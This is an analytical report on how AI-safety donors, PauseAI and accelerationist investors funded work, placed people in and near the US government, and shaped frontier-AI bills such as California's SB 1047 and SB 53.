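Da Rui and Fournes report that PauseAI spent less than $600,000 between its founding in 2023 and the middle of 2026, and that it expected to run out of money in October 2026. They asked for $300,000 a year to keep the group running, or about $1 million to grow and hire a policy director and a fundraiser. With $3.5 million, they would also run the group's first paid advertising. PauseAI's largest funder, the Future of Life Institute, got much of its money from a single gift of cryptocurrency in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, the creator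 of Ethereum.

PauseAI UK costs about £100,000 a year, including staff. The international organisation used to pay for all of this, but in 2026 it told national groups to raise their own funds and could support the British one only until the end of June. PauseAI UK had no money secured beyond that date, although it had just helped to organise the largest protest about AI risk so far. In August, Coefficient committed $352 million to AI safety work, roughly 600 times PauseAI's entire three-year budget.

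### The sums

Totals for AI policy are hard to find because funders categorize their work differently. An overview on Longterm Wiki gives $63.6 million for Open Philanthropy in 2024. The funder's own figure for that year, in Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), is $168 million, but it covers technical safety research, security and training new people, and excludes policy. *A genealogy of AI safety*, a history on LessWrong, counts $18.4 million for governance work in 2023, up from $0.4 million in 2018. The 2019 grant to CSET was three times as large as that 2023 figure. Records of individual grants are more reliable, and Longterm Wiki has copied many of them, including those for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy and SeedAI, two AI policy groups.

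| Date | Sum | Donor and recipient | What it covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | $55m | Open Philanthropy to CSET | Launch of a think tank on technology and security, including AI | Politico |
| 2021 | $42m | Open Philanthropy to CSET | Further support | Politico |
| Late 2022 | $5.2m | Open Philanthropy to the Center for AI Safety | A grant to the group that organised the May 2023 statement on extinction risk | Politico |
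| April 2023 | $5.5m | Open Philanthropy to RAND | Research on risks from advanced AI; a further $10m in May was for biosecurity | Politico |
| March 2025 | $1.6m | Open Philanthropy to SeedAI | General support, including policy on testing AI | Longterm Wiki |
| 2025 | $11.5m | Open Philanthropy to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy | General support for two years | Longterm Wiki |
| 2025 | $34.3m | Tallinn, through SFF, to 88 grants | All causes, mostly AI, with technical research included | Manifund |
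| 2026 | $63.1m | Tallinn ($34.1m) and Moskovitz ($29.0m), through SFF, to 115 grants | The main grant round, again wider than policy | Manifund |
| 2023 to mid-2026 | Under $0.6m | All donors to PauseAI | Its whole budget in more than 15 countries, without PauseAI US | da Rui and Fournes |

Much of the work that effective altruists funded would not have happened without their money. CSET depended almost entirely on Open Philanthropy. Berger told Smith that research groups such as Redwood "clearly would not exist" without philanthropy. He has an interest in thinking so, but he also pointed out that government institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Venture capital firms, by contrast, would have lobbied against AI rules even without e/acc.

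### What donors would pay for

Professional grantmakers tend to fund things that look like research. US tax law also penalises private foundations that pay for lobbying, which pushed effective altruist money towards think tanks and fellowships for government staff. The resulting proposals were technical, such as testing and licensing. In April 2023, the month of the AI grant to RAND, RAND's Jeff Alstott was circulating a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI, which he said he had shared with about 40 congressional staff. RAND told Politico that the money had no bearing on its recommendations. Matheny and Alstott were already close to effective altruism, so the donor may simply have picked people who agreed with it.

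Tallinn answers to nobody and has asked for tougher measures. His published priorities include speed limits on AI development, certificates for data centres, committees with a veto, and off-switches. Investors mainly want no rules, and they need lobbyists more than researchers to get that. PauseAI relies on volunteers and a few small donors, so it can make demands that would ruin shareholders.

The same habits made large funders slow to back protest. Coefficient finds most of its grants through its own research and prefers outcomes it can estimate. When PauseAI UK appealed for money, it described a future in which an AI disaster leads a million people to march and the prime minister to open talks on a pause. One sceptic gave a 50% chance that the protests would keep doubling until then, a 10% chance of such a disaster and a 10% chance that the government would respond, for a combined chance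 of 0.5%. The organiser replied that a government would be much more likely to act after a disaster, and that the chance of one was nearer 30%. PauseAI's effect also depends on how many people would march without it, which neither of them could know.

Donors have other worries about a mass movement. Commenters on da Rui and Fournes's appeal feared that companies could capture whatever regulation the movement won and use it to entrench themselves, and thought private negotiation would be safer. Da Rui and Fournes answered that companies find it harder to twist a single clear demand. One commenter would not donate to PauseAI US while Holly Elmore was there, citing her personal attacks on people in AI safety, or to the international group while it shared the name. According to Manifund, SFF's organisers do not want to support work that would predictably inflame public debate about AI. PauseAI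 US once headed a fundraising page on Manifund with the complaint that SFF's main round "did us dirty".

Elmore accuses effective altruists of protecting their access to AI companies. That may explain some of the reluctance, but Tallinn, a large early investor in Anthropic, still pays for work on off-switches. Fear of backlash and doubt that a pause is possible explain more of it. One reader was even drawn to PauseAI US because Anthropic's employees were unlikely to fund it.

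### The "doomer industrial complex"

In November 2025 David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised President Trump on AI, blamed public fear of the technology on a $1 billion campaign by what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex" (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on the writer Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with existential risk and traced much of their money to Moskovitz, Tallinn, Buterin and Bankman-Fried. She concluded that the movement was "a top down one". Sacks also cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI would do more good than harm, and attributed the difference to "propaganda money".

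Weiss-Blatt was right that a few people supplied most of the money, and the sums have grown since. But her $1 billion figure included money for studying or reducing the risk as well as publicising it, and the largest grants went to research. The poll proves little, since China and the United States differ in many ways besides their charities. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about EA, told Fortune that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the dangers these donors talk about. This was a good reply in 2025, but it is weaker now because PauseAI has begun to campaign on jobs to introduce the subject of extinction, and the Future of Life Institute pays online creators for content that covers companies' "race-to-replace" people.

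Some of the money goes directly to the media. Tani (2026) reported in October that a Silicon Valley nonprofit close to the AI safety movement planned to spend $10 million on journalism. Undisclosed payments to influencers are a more serious problem, because readers can allow for a sponsor's influence only if they know about the sponsor.

Open Philanthropy replied to Sacks that it supported "thoughtful nonpartisan work" on AI's risks and also valued what the technology could do for science and growth. Mark Beall, who led AI policy at the Defense Department before co-founding Gladstone AI, told VentureBeat that officials had worked on AI risk long before effective altruists reached Washington, and that anyone who believed officials were being duped was wrong.

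### Shares in AI companies

The conflict-of-interest charge is older and better supported. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and Moskovitz joined the same Anthropic funding round as Tallinn in 2021. When Politico investigated in 2023, Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's grants on AI policy, sat on Anthropic's board. Karnofsky was married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, and had once shared a home with its chief executive, her brother Dario. Matheny had just joined the trust that oversees the company. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts paid by Open Philanthropy would introduce licences that only the largest companies could obtain.

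Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, answered that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic and that the 2017 gift to OpenAI came with no shares. He argued that rules for the most powerful models would burden rich companies and spare smaller ones. Levine was right about small firms that build weaker systems, but a start-up trying to catch up with OpenAI would face the full cost with less money to pay it. The charge also depends on Anthropic having wanted what the grantees proposed, and it apparently didn't want licensing. Its co-founder Jack Clark had publicly opposed licensing that June because it looked like "picking winners".

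Moskovitz promised that any profit from Anthropic would go back into his philanthropy. In 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit they have not named, a spokesperson told The New York Times. They will therefore not get richer if Anthropic does, but the causes they support might receive more money. Kevin Bass, a critic who posted his own "audit" on X in September 2026, valued the shares at more than $7 billion and claimed that organisations such as METR had too much at stake to let Anthropic fail. He accuses the same network of exaggerating the danger of AI and of being too dependent on Anthropic to judge its models fairly. The two accusations are consistent only if frightening people about AI helps to sell it, as Bass believes.

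People friendlier to the movement share the worry about dependence. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI now rises and falls with the value of the companies under scrutiny. Chen (2026) asks in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* what would happen if that value fell by 80%, and suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are both heavily exposed to such a fall. One adviser who commented on the questions thought a crash might matter less than it seems, because safety work would be less urgent if AI stalled.

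Coefficient has since partly met the objection. In October 2026 it announced that, by default, it and Good Ventures would give any future shares from their AI and biosecurity investments to a charity that distributes mosquito nets. Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) describes the pledge. The commitment removes a motive for favouring those companies in policy grants, but it doesn't affect the much larger Anthropic holding.

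Accelerationist donors have a more direct conflict of interest. Andreessen Horowitz owns stakes in many AI companies, including OpenAI, and its partners and investors keep the profits. Light regulation saves those companies money, whereas a safety rule might help or hurt Anthropic. Sacks made his accusation while working on AI policy under White House ethics waivers, which he needed because of his own investments. Investors can fairly answer that they also lose money if AI causes a disaster, and that they know the industry well. Adelstein defended the safety funders by saying that an argument is no worse because rich people agree with it, and this applies equally to Andreessen.

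Outsiders can check the safety funders' spending more easily, though not completely. Coefficient publishes a database of its grants, but Manifund found that it omits the largest AI safety grant Coefficient has made, $160 million for Resolution, a new research organisation. The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large part of OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was completing more than $130 million in grants to make society more resilient to AI. By November it had not published a list of them.

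## How members got jobs in and near government

Few people in Congress know much about AI. Irwin (2026) reports in *Rep. Nathaniel Moran is hiring a dedicated AI staffer* that in October 2026 no member of the House of Representatives appeared to employ anyone who worked only on AI. Most offices assign AI to an aide who also covers several other subjects and relies on briefings from committee staff. These offices have good reason to accept an expert whose salary someone else pays. Effective altruists used this shortage of expertise to build a route into government. Investors who favoured acceleration had a more direct route, because President Trump appointed them.

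### From career advice to a permanent job

The effective altruist route starts with advice from 80,000 Hours, which has long recommended AI policy as a career. The movement's websites also advertise openings. A listing on effectivealtruism.org, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, categorises the programme under "global catastrophic risks". On LessWrong, *Want to work on US emerging tech policy* advertised one or two years of paid work in Washington, with no policy experience required.

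The Horizon Institute for Public Service, which runs this fellowship, grew out of CSET, the Georgetown think tank. Its director, Remco Zwetsloot, had helped launch CSET and recruit its staff. He told The Chronicle of Philanthropy, in *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), that he kept meeting people who understood the technology but were risky to hire because they had never worked in policy. In 2022 Open Philanthropy set aside nearly $3 million for a first group of fellows. Zwetsloot ran the project as a consultant to the foundation until Horizon became a separate nonprofit.

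Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the timetable for the next group. Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid test. From January to March, successful applicants train part-time online, learning how the federal government works and how to write a memo, and then meet policy experts at a weekend in Washington. In April and May they approach the offices that interest them, and Horizon helps with introductions and interview practice. Nearly all find a place. They start full-time that summer, for six months or a year, and may be able to renew once. The host directs their work and Horizon pays their salary, which ranges from $78,000 for beginners to $190,000 or more for people with long experience. Beginners may go only to think tanks.

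The last step is a permanent job, and Horizon says that over 90% of its alumni have moved into full-time work in policy or government. Zwetsloot told the Chronicle that he avoided setting pay so high that it would attract people who would later refuse a government salary. The programme has grown quickly. Politico found more than a dozen fellows in 2023. By 2026 Horizon had placed over 80 people and was training 35 more, its largest group yet, according to its job advertisement *Senior Program Associate*. Its hosts have included the White House, the Defense, State and Commerce departments, Senate committees, and think tanks as different as RAND and the conservative Heritage Foundation.

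GovAI, which began at Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford, offers a shorter route into policy work. Its *DC Summer Fellowship 2026* paid $21,000 for three months in Washington, where each fellow researched a topic under a supervisor and met people who work on AI policy. At least eight people took part, according to GovAI's *DC Summer Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026). GovAI says people connected with it have worked at the National Security Council, the Senate, the EU's AI Office and Britain's AI Security Institute. But its list combines alumni, affiliates and staff, so it is little evidence of how the summer fellowship itself affects careers.

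CSET and RAND employ people later in their careers and also host Horizon fellows. Senior staff at either may be invited to testify before Congress. In September 2023 Jeff Alstott of RAND, who had worked with Jason Matheny in the Biden White House, told a Senate panel about existential risks from AI, and CSET's director testified beside him. Senator Mitt Romney said that testimony of this kind had underscored "the fright that exists in my soul". But Marek Posard, a sociologist at RAND, told VentureBeat that neither effective altruism nor e/acc was "particularly helpful" for policy.

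### What reporters found

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* made Horizon widely known in October 2023. Senator Chuck Schumer, then the majority leader, relied on Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young for AI legislation, and each of the three had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who wanted to license advanced AI, had a fellow who came straight from OpenAI. Photographs from a closed Senate forum on AI showed at least two fellows.

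The offices described more modest roles. Heinrich's spokesperson said his fellow always worked under senior aides, and Young's said his fellow did little work on AI. The Senate Commerce Committee had hired its fellow permanently, but an aide said the fellow had worked mostly on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law on semiconductors and research. Blumenthal's spokesperson would not say whether his fellow was helping with the licensing plan.

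Horizon and Open Philanthropy said they did not screen applicants for their beliefs about AI. Politico found an Open Philanthropy document from August 2022 that partly contradicts them. It said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the foundation's interest in global catastrophic risks, but also that the programme valued "ideological diversity" and expected no particular worldview. Even without screening, a programme that advertises on LessWrong will attract people who worry about AI. Horizon also reaches other applicants through university careers offices, such as those at Binghamton and Rutgers, which circulate its advertisements.

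Zwetsloot told Politico that the fellowship was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that Horizon did not direct fellows to particular offices. He told the Chronicle that Horizon refuses money from donors who want to influence specific policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy's spokesman said the foundation had taken no active part in selecting, training or placing fellows, even while Zwetsloot was its consultant.

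Zwetsloot did not tell Politico how much of Horizon's money still came from Open Philanthropy, and outsiders cannot easily work it out. Moskovitz and Tuna's Good Ventures gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists tax filings in which most of the 2024 money came through donor-advised funds, which hold money for donors and pass it on at their request. The filings name only the fund. The stated purpose of the largest gift, $7.5 million from the National Philanthropic Trust, is "HEALTH". Horizon says that its donors span the political spectrum, and one early supporter was the family fund of Joe Lonsdale, a conservative technology investor. The filings don't show how the larger sums divide across that spectrum.

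The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, published two years after Politico's report, counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Its best evidence of influence concerned limits on selling advanced chips to China, which many effective altruists support. Horizon's own profiles said that one fellow worked on "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and that another researched them at the Commerce Department bureau that enforces them. Both received offers to stay in government. Senator Jim Banks, who also hosted a fellow, introduced a bill to give American customers priority in buying the best chips, but his office did not answer when asked whether the fellow had helped with it.

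These cases show that fellows worked on subjects that mattered to the movement, but not that they changed anyone's mind, because national security hawks in both parties already wanted chip controls. Horizon replied that the host organisation decides what fellows do. A person close to the institute told the Examiner that some fellows doubt effective altruist ideas, and a few have published essays against heavy regulation of AI.

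### The White House records

The most detailed documents concern a more senior hire. Matheny, CSET's founding director, worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) draws on records the paper obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. They show that Matheny brought in Benjamin Buchanan, who ran CSET's work on AI and cybersecurity, to help write the administration's AI policy. Buchanan became one of the main designers of its limits on chip exports.

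The Examiner connected Open Philanthropy's funding of nearly all of CSET to its main donor Moskovitz's investment in Anthropic, and to Anthropic's later support for the chip limits. The connection is weak in two places. Anthropic was a few months old when Matheny and Buchanan entered government, and its letter urging the Trump administration to keep the limits came roughly four years later. The records also show that the government reimbursed Georgetown every month for Buchanan's pay. The Examiner acknowledged that donors often support people who already agree with them. The records do establish that a think tank built with effective altruist money supplied both the official who did the hiring and the person hired.

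Senator Ted Cruz had complained about such arrangements in letters to federal agencies in 2024. He named Moskovitz and argued that AI companies were shaping Biden's policy "from the inside". Buchanan told the Examiner that he had followed every legal and ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff. He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

### The rules on privately paid staff

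The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets federal agencies borrow people from universities and some nonprofits. Fellows in Congress must follow their chamber's ethics rules, and presidential advisers can serve in a separate category with looser terms.

| Post | Who pays | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Fellow in a congressional office | Usually the group that runs the fellowship | The House Ethics Manual bars duties that benefit the sponsor, apart from broadening the fellow's knowledge. The Senate requires outsiders who work full time for more than 90 days a year to accept its code of conduct in writing |
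| University or nonprofit employee on loan to an agency | The home institution, the agency or both | Two years, with an extension of up to two more. Criminal law bars officials from particular matters that affect their own finances or their employer's |
| Special government employee | The government or nobody; the adviser may keep an outside job | 130 days of work in any 365. The same criminal law applies, but officials can waive it |

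Outside groups paid for staff in Congress long before Horizon did. IEEE-USA, an engineers' association, has its own congressional fellowships, and its fellows are employed by neither the association nor Congress, according to its *General Information*. Zwetsloot and Open Philanthropy both cited TechCongress and the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) as other groups that pay for technical fellows. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to AAAS, according to Impala's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. TechCongress is therefore not an entirely independent precedent, although the AAAS programme is decades older than Horizon.

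The dispute is over whether a fellow's sponsor is Horizon or the donor behind it. Horizon takes no policy positions, so a fellow who helps to draft an AI bill does nothing for it, but the same work may advance the donor's cause. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, counts the donor as the sponsor. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues in which their funders have policy interests. The criminal law covers an official's own money and employer but not the employer's donors.

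David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted the funding disclosed. He compared Horizon to a hypothetical foundation through which the American Israel Public Affairs Committee paid for foreign policy experts in congressional offices. Zwetsloot replied that corporate lobbyists can easily overpower offices without their own experts, and that he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary. That is a fair argument for having fellows, but it doesn't address Skaggs's concern about who pays for them, since an office could accept a fellow and also disclose the donors.

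### Appointment from the top

Accelerationists did not need a training course to get government jobs. Andreessen said in December 2024 that he was spending half his time at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's home in Florida, helping to choose staff for the new administration. His former business partner Sriram Krishnan became senior adviser on AI policy, and David Sacks became the president's "AI and crypto czar". Michael Kratsios, who had been chief of staff at Peter Thiel's investment firm, took over the White House science office. Revolving Door Project's *Introducing Our AI Villains Tracker* (2026) documents their careers and investments. The watchdog group is hostile to them, but their appointments are a matter of public record.

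These appointments put supporters of acceleration in charge of policy. Sacks helped write the AI Action Plan within six months and oversaw a national policy framework in March 2026. Both documents supported preemption of state laws. The Revolving Door Project repeats a former White House official's claim that the chief lobbyist for Andreessen's firm could veto any AI proposal. The claim comes from one unnamed source, and the administration's later history makes it hard to believe.

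Sacks served as a special government employee. The Revolving Door Project notes that he stayed in the job well beyond 130 days after his appointment, but the 130-day limit for such employees counts only days worked, so the dates alone do not prove he exceeded it. The White House gave him waivers for his conflict of interest, which was more direct than a Horizon fellow's.

The e/acc movement contributed little to these careers. Andreessen had adopted its slogan, but Sacks, Krishnan and Kratsios were investors or had worked for one, and Trump had his own reasons to reward an industry that helped pay for his campaign. Their position also depended on the rest of Trump's coalition. His supporters fought over Krishnan's appointment because Krishnan backed skilled immigration, as Brady (2026) recalls in *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration*.

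### From a newsletter to the White House

Dean Ball took a third route. He wrote his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, while working at the Mercatus Center, a free-market research institute. He criticised proposals for regulating AI but took the prospect of very powerful systems seriously, which was uncommon among conservatives who opposed regulation. In spring 2025 he joined the White House science office, where he became a main drafter of the AI Action Plan. He left that August, a few weeks after the plan came out. By December he was a senior fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, according to AI:AM's *Dean Ball*.

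Ball did not belong to any of the four movements. His case suggests that a writer without a movement's fellowship or a fortune can help shape policy, as long as the people in power already share much of his outlook. The routes also overlap, since his new employer has hosted Horizon fellows. Pause activists, who could not afford even one policy director, have no comparable route into government.

### Seats inside AI companies

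Some posts outside government also affect policy, because companies decide when to release AI models and what outsiders may learn about them. The movement's most powerful posts of this kind were on the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI. Holden Karnofsky joined the board in 2017 as part of Open Philanthropy's grant. He left in 2021, the same year that Helen Toner of CSET, who had previously worked at Open Philanthropy, joined.

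On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. More than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Altman returned within five days, and Toner and another director, Tasha McCauley, lost their seats.

Many people took Altman's dismissal from OpenAI for an effective altruist coup. VentureBeat noted that all the directors who were not employees had connections with the movement, but these varied widely. Toner had worked for the movement's largest funder, and McCauley was a trustee of the British arm of Effective Ventures. Adam D'Angelo's clearest link was a business one, a seat on the board of Moskovitz's software company, and he remained an OpenAI director after Altman returned. The board cited concerns about Altman's honesty, and Toner has since given the same explanation. The directors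 had full legal authority over OpenAI, but its staff and investors could stop them from carrying out their decision.

Matheny gave up his seat on Anthropic's trust by the end of 2023.

Evaluators, the organisations that test AI models for dangerous abilities, have gained a narrower kind of access. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR had access much like an employee's. It compared them to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, but it can insist on narrow redactions. In November OpenAI described agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. OpenAI can remove confidential information from what they publish and ask them to delay publication.

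METR and Apollo Research grew directly out of the movements. METR began in 2022 as a project of the Alignment Research Center, whose founder, Paul Christiano, had written for the rationalists' forums for years. Apollo Research announced itself in a LessWrong post in May 2023. Goodfire is a venture-backed start-up. The evaluators' work matters to officials, who have few other independent accounts of what unreleased models can do. But companies grant the evaluators access by agreement, and a company that dislikes a report could decline to renew it.

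### When administrations change

Appointees have the most power but stay in government for the shortest time. Matheny and Buchanan helped build Biden's chip policy, but the Trump administration rescinded his broadest chip rule in 2025. Members of Trump's own team then began leaving in the middle of his term. Sacks stepped down in March 2026, and by June Krishnan was about to follow, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned* (Collins, 2026) reports that Chris Fall, who ran the federal centre that tests AI models, resigned in July after three months without giving a reason. Susie Wiles, the chief of staff who had come to coordinate AI policy, later left that post too, and The Information's *White House Moves to Fill ‘Void’ on AI and Cyber Policy* describes the resulting gap.

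Policy moved away from the accelerationists as they left. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick imposed export controls on Anthropic's best models, which Axios described as effectively a licensing regime, the kind of rule that accelerationists had fought hardest. New models had alarmed the Treasury about risks to banks, so the accelerationists' departure was probably not the main cause. They also kept some influence. Ryan Baasch, an aide on the National Economic Council, carried on their campaign for preemption. Sacks became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, where 12 of the 13 members are executives or investors with large interests in AI. In May, two months after he gave up his post, he reportedly helped Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg persuade Trump to abandon an order on frontier AI and issue a weaker one.

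Horizon's fellows have less power but are harder to remove, because they are spread across both parties, several branches of government and many think tanks. Horizon's largest group arrived under a president who opposes most of what effective altruists want, and it now faces open hostility. In September 2026 the Defense Department posted "Americanism, not effective altruism" on X, as Scribner (2026) reports in *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of "sanctimonious rhetoric", according to Forlini (2026), in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*. Two months before the post, Horizon had listed the same department among the places where its alumni work. Such attacks give fellows and their hosts a reason to keep quiet about links to the movement, so they are less likely to make the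 disclosure Skaggs wanted.

Most of Congress's AI expertise is on committee staffs, and those jobs also depend on elections. Irwin notes that the majority party hires most committee staff. Democrats won both chambers in November 2026 and will do that hiring from January, so some of Horizon's alumni may lose their jobs while others find new openings.

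## Writing bills and blocking them

The movements' clearest effect on the law is the requirement that companies building frontier AI write, publish and follow a safety plan. An AI evaluation group proposed such plans on its website in September 2023. California made them compulsory two years later, and New York followed. Companies and investors that had failed to stop the states then asked the federal government to overrule them.

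### Safety plans before the law

The evaluator was ARC Evals, now METR, and it called the plans "responsible scaling policies". A company with such a policy states which dangerous abilities its present precautions can handle. It tests new models for those abilities and stops training or releasing models if it finds more danger than the precautions can contain. Anthropic had published a policy of this kind a week earlier and credited ARC Evals with helping. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published theirs over the next eight months. In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments they would publish such plans.

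On LessWrong, rationalists disagreed about the proposal. Paul Christiano, whose research centre had housed ARC Evals, thought voluntary policies would make good regulation more likely. Simeon Campos, founder of the nonprofit SaferAI, objected that the policies were too vague to count as risk management and would falsely reassure governments.

Luke Muehlhauser of Open Philanthropy had written a broader list, "12 tentative ideas for US AI policy", in April 2023. He suggested that the government license frontier models and large computing clusters, require tests and outside audits, collect reports of accidents and clarify developers' liability. He also wanted a way to shut down a dangerous training run quickly.

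### California's SB 1047

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In California, an outside group can "sponsor" a bill by bringing the idea to a legislator and usually helping to draft and defend the text. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) lists the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action as the bill's sponsors.

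Of the three groups, only the Action Fund came directly from the movements. It was the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Open Philanthropy had funded. Encode Justice began in 2020 as a student campaign against the use of algorithms in bail decisions. Economic Security California Action works on incomes and corporate power. Its director, Teri Olle, said in a release from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener that it was time to hold Big Tech accountable for its "outsized influence and unchecked power".

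The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 computing operations and more than $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, build the ability to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol explaining how it would test for danger and when it would order a shutdown. The developer would also have had to follow the protocol, publish a redacted copy, and show the attorney general the full version on request.

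Under the bill, developers could not release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain cyberattacks or crimes, or comparably grave harm. From 2026, an outside auditor would check each developer every year. For a violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to the public, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations.

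Much of this matches the movements' writing. The protocol resembles a responsible scaling policy, including the conditions for stopping. The clauses on audits, accident reports, liability and shutdown have counterparts in Muehlhauser's list. This doesn't prove that the drafters worked from his list, since engineers and lawyers use similar tools in other industries. The bill leaves out licensing, his most ambitious idea, as the committee stressed.

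SB 1047 took its computing figures from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set 10^26 operations as the point at which developers must report to the federal government. The bill's definition of a computing cluster also repeated the order's figures for networking and speed. Benjamin Buchanan, formerly of CSET, was the White House's special adviser on AI when Biden signed the order, so people close to the movements may have influenced the figures indirectly. The bill also proposed CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and start-ups, which had little to do with the risk of extinction but fitted Economic Security California Action's aim of reducing large companies' hold on AI.

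Critics said there was a conflict of interest among the sponsors. Dan Hendrycks, who directed the Center for AI Safety, had co-founded Gray Swan, a start-up that tests AI systems and could have sold its services to companies facing audits. He gave up his stake in July 2024.

### The campaign against SB 1047

Dean Ball, who later helped write the AI Action Plan, attacked the bill in his newsletter within days of its introduction, under the title "California's Effort to Strangle AI". The state Senate still passed it 32 to 1 in May. Opposition grew over the summer, when Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator began to organise founders against it. They warned that developers could go to prison for failing to foresee misuse. Wiener replied that developers risked prison only if they lied to the state under penalty of perjury, and he later removed the perjury provision.

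The opponents' best argument concerned open models, whose weights (the numbers that a model learns in training) anyone can download and change. In the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter on California Bill SB 1047*, opponents argued that restricting these models would harm the safety research that depends on them. The Assembly committee answered that the shutdown rule applied only to copies that the developer itself controlled. That was true, but the bill would also have required developers to take reasonable care over modified copies, unless whoever modified them had spent more than $10 million on computing power. A company that published its weights would therefore have had some responsibility for what strangers did with cheaply modified copies. People who think open models could help terrorists regard this responsibility as the purpose of the law, while people who doubt it see a reason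 for companies to stop publishing weights.

Andrew Ng, a prominent AI researcher and investor, told KQED that start-ups would end up hiring lawyers and auditors to guard against "purely hypothetical risks". Few start-ups could spend $100 million on one model, so this objection was weaker than the objection about open models. Nathan Calvin of the Action Fund replied that people could support the bill without believing that an AI might wake up and kill everyone. Four supporters, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called the bill "remarkably light-touch" in an open letter.

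Wiener made large concessions. The June version would have created a Frontier Model Division to supervise developers, required "reasonable assurance" of safety, and let the attorney general ask a court to order a model deleted. The final version dropped the division and the deletion clause, and required "reasonable care", a familiar standard in American law. Anthropic had asked for several of these changes. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed it.

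Eight Democratic members of Congress from California also wrote to Newsom against the bill, and Nancy Pelosi issued a statement. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Gandhi replied for Encode Justice that they were repeating industry talking points. The final version passed the Assembly 48 to 16 and the Senate 30 to 9, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Opposing votes in the Senate had risen from one to nine even though the bill had become milder, which suggests that the campaign against it was working.

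E/acc had a small part in this campaign. Brian Chau's Alliance for the Future argued against the bill. The Chamber of Progress' *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA* lists the alliance's chairman, Perry Metzger, among the bill's many opponents. It also lists Quintin Pope, who had criticised Yudkowsky's arguments on LessWrong, so not everyone from the forums supported the bill. Trade associations, investors and large companies had the lobbyists. Andreessen Horowitz hired Axiom Advisors, co-founded by Jason Kinney, a friend of Newsom.

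Lobbying disclosures cannot establish what each group achieved. California requires employers of lobbyists to report their total spending and the bills they tried to influence, but not how much they spent on each bill or what wording they proposed. Legislative committees' lists of supporters and opponents do show which side each group took.

Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, regardless of how people used them, and could give the public a false sense of security about smaller ones. Accelerationists would not have objected that a bill regulated too few models. But this objection cannot have been his only reason, because a year later he signed a law with the same computing threshold of 10^26 operations.

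### What survived in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom appointed experts to recommend another approach. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, was one of the group's leaders. She had published an article against SB 1047, and Andreessen Horowitz had invested in her start-up. The group's report, published in June 2025, recommended publishing safety information, reporting incidents, and protecting whistleblowers. Wiener then added these ideas to a smaller bill, SB 53. Encode AI (2025), formerly Encode Justice, said the additions would put the experts' recommendations into law.

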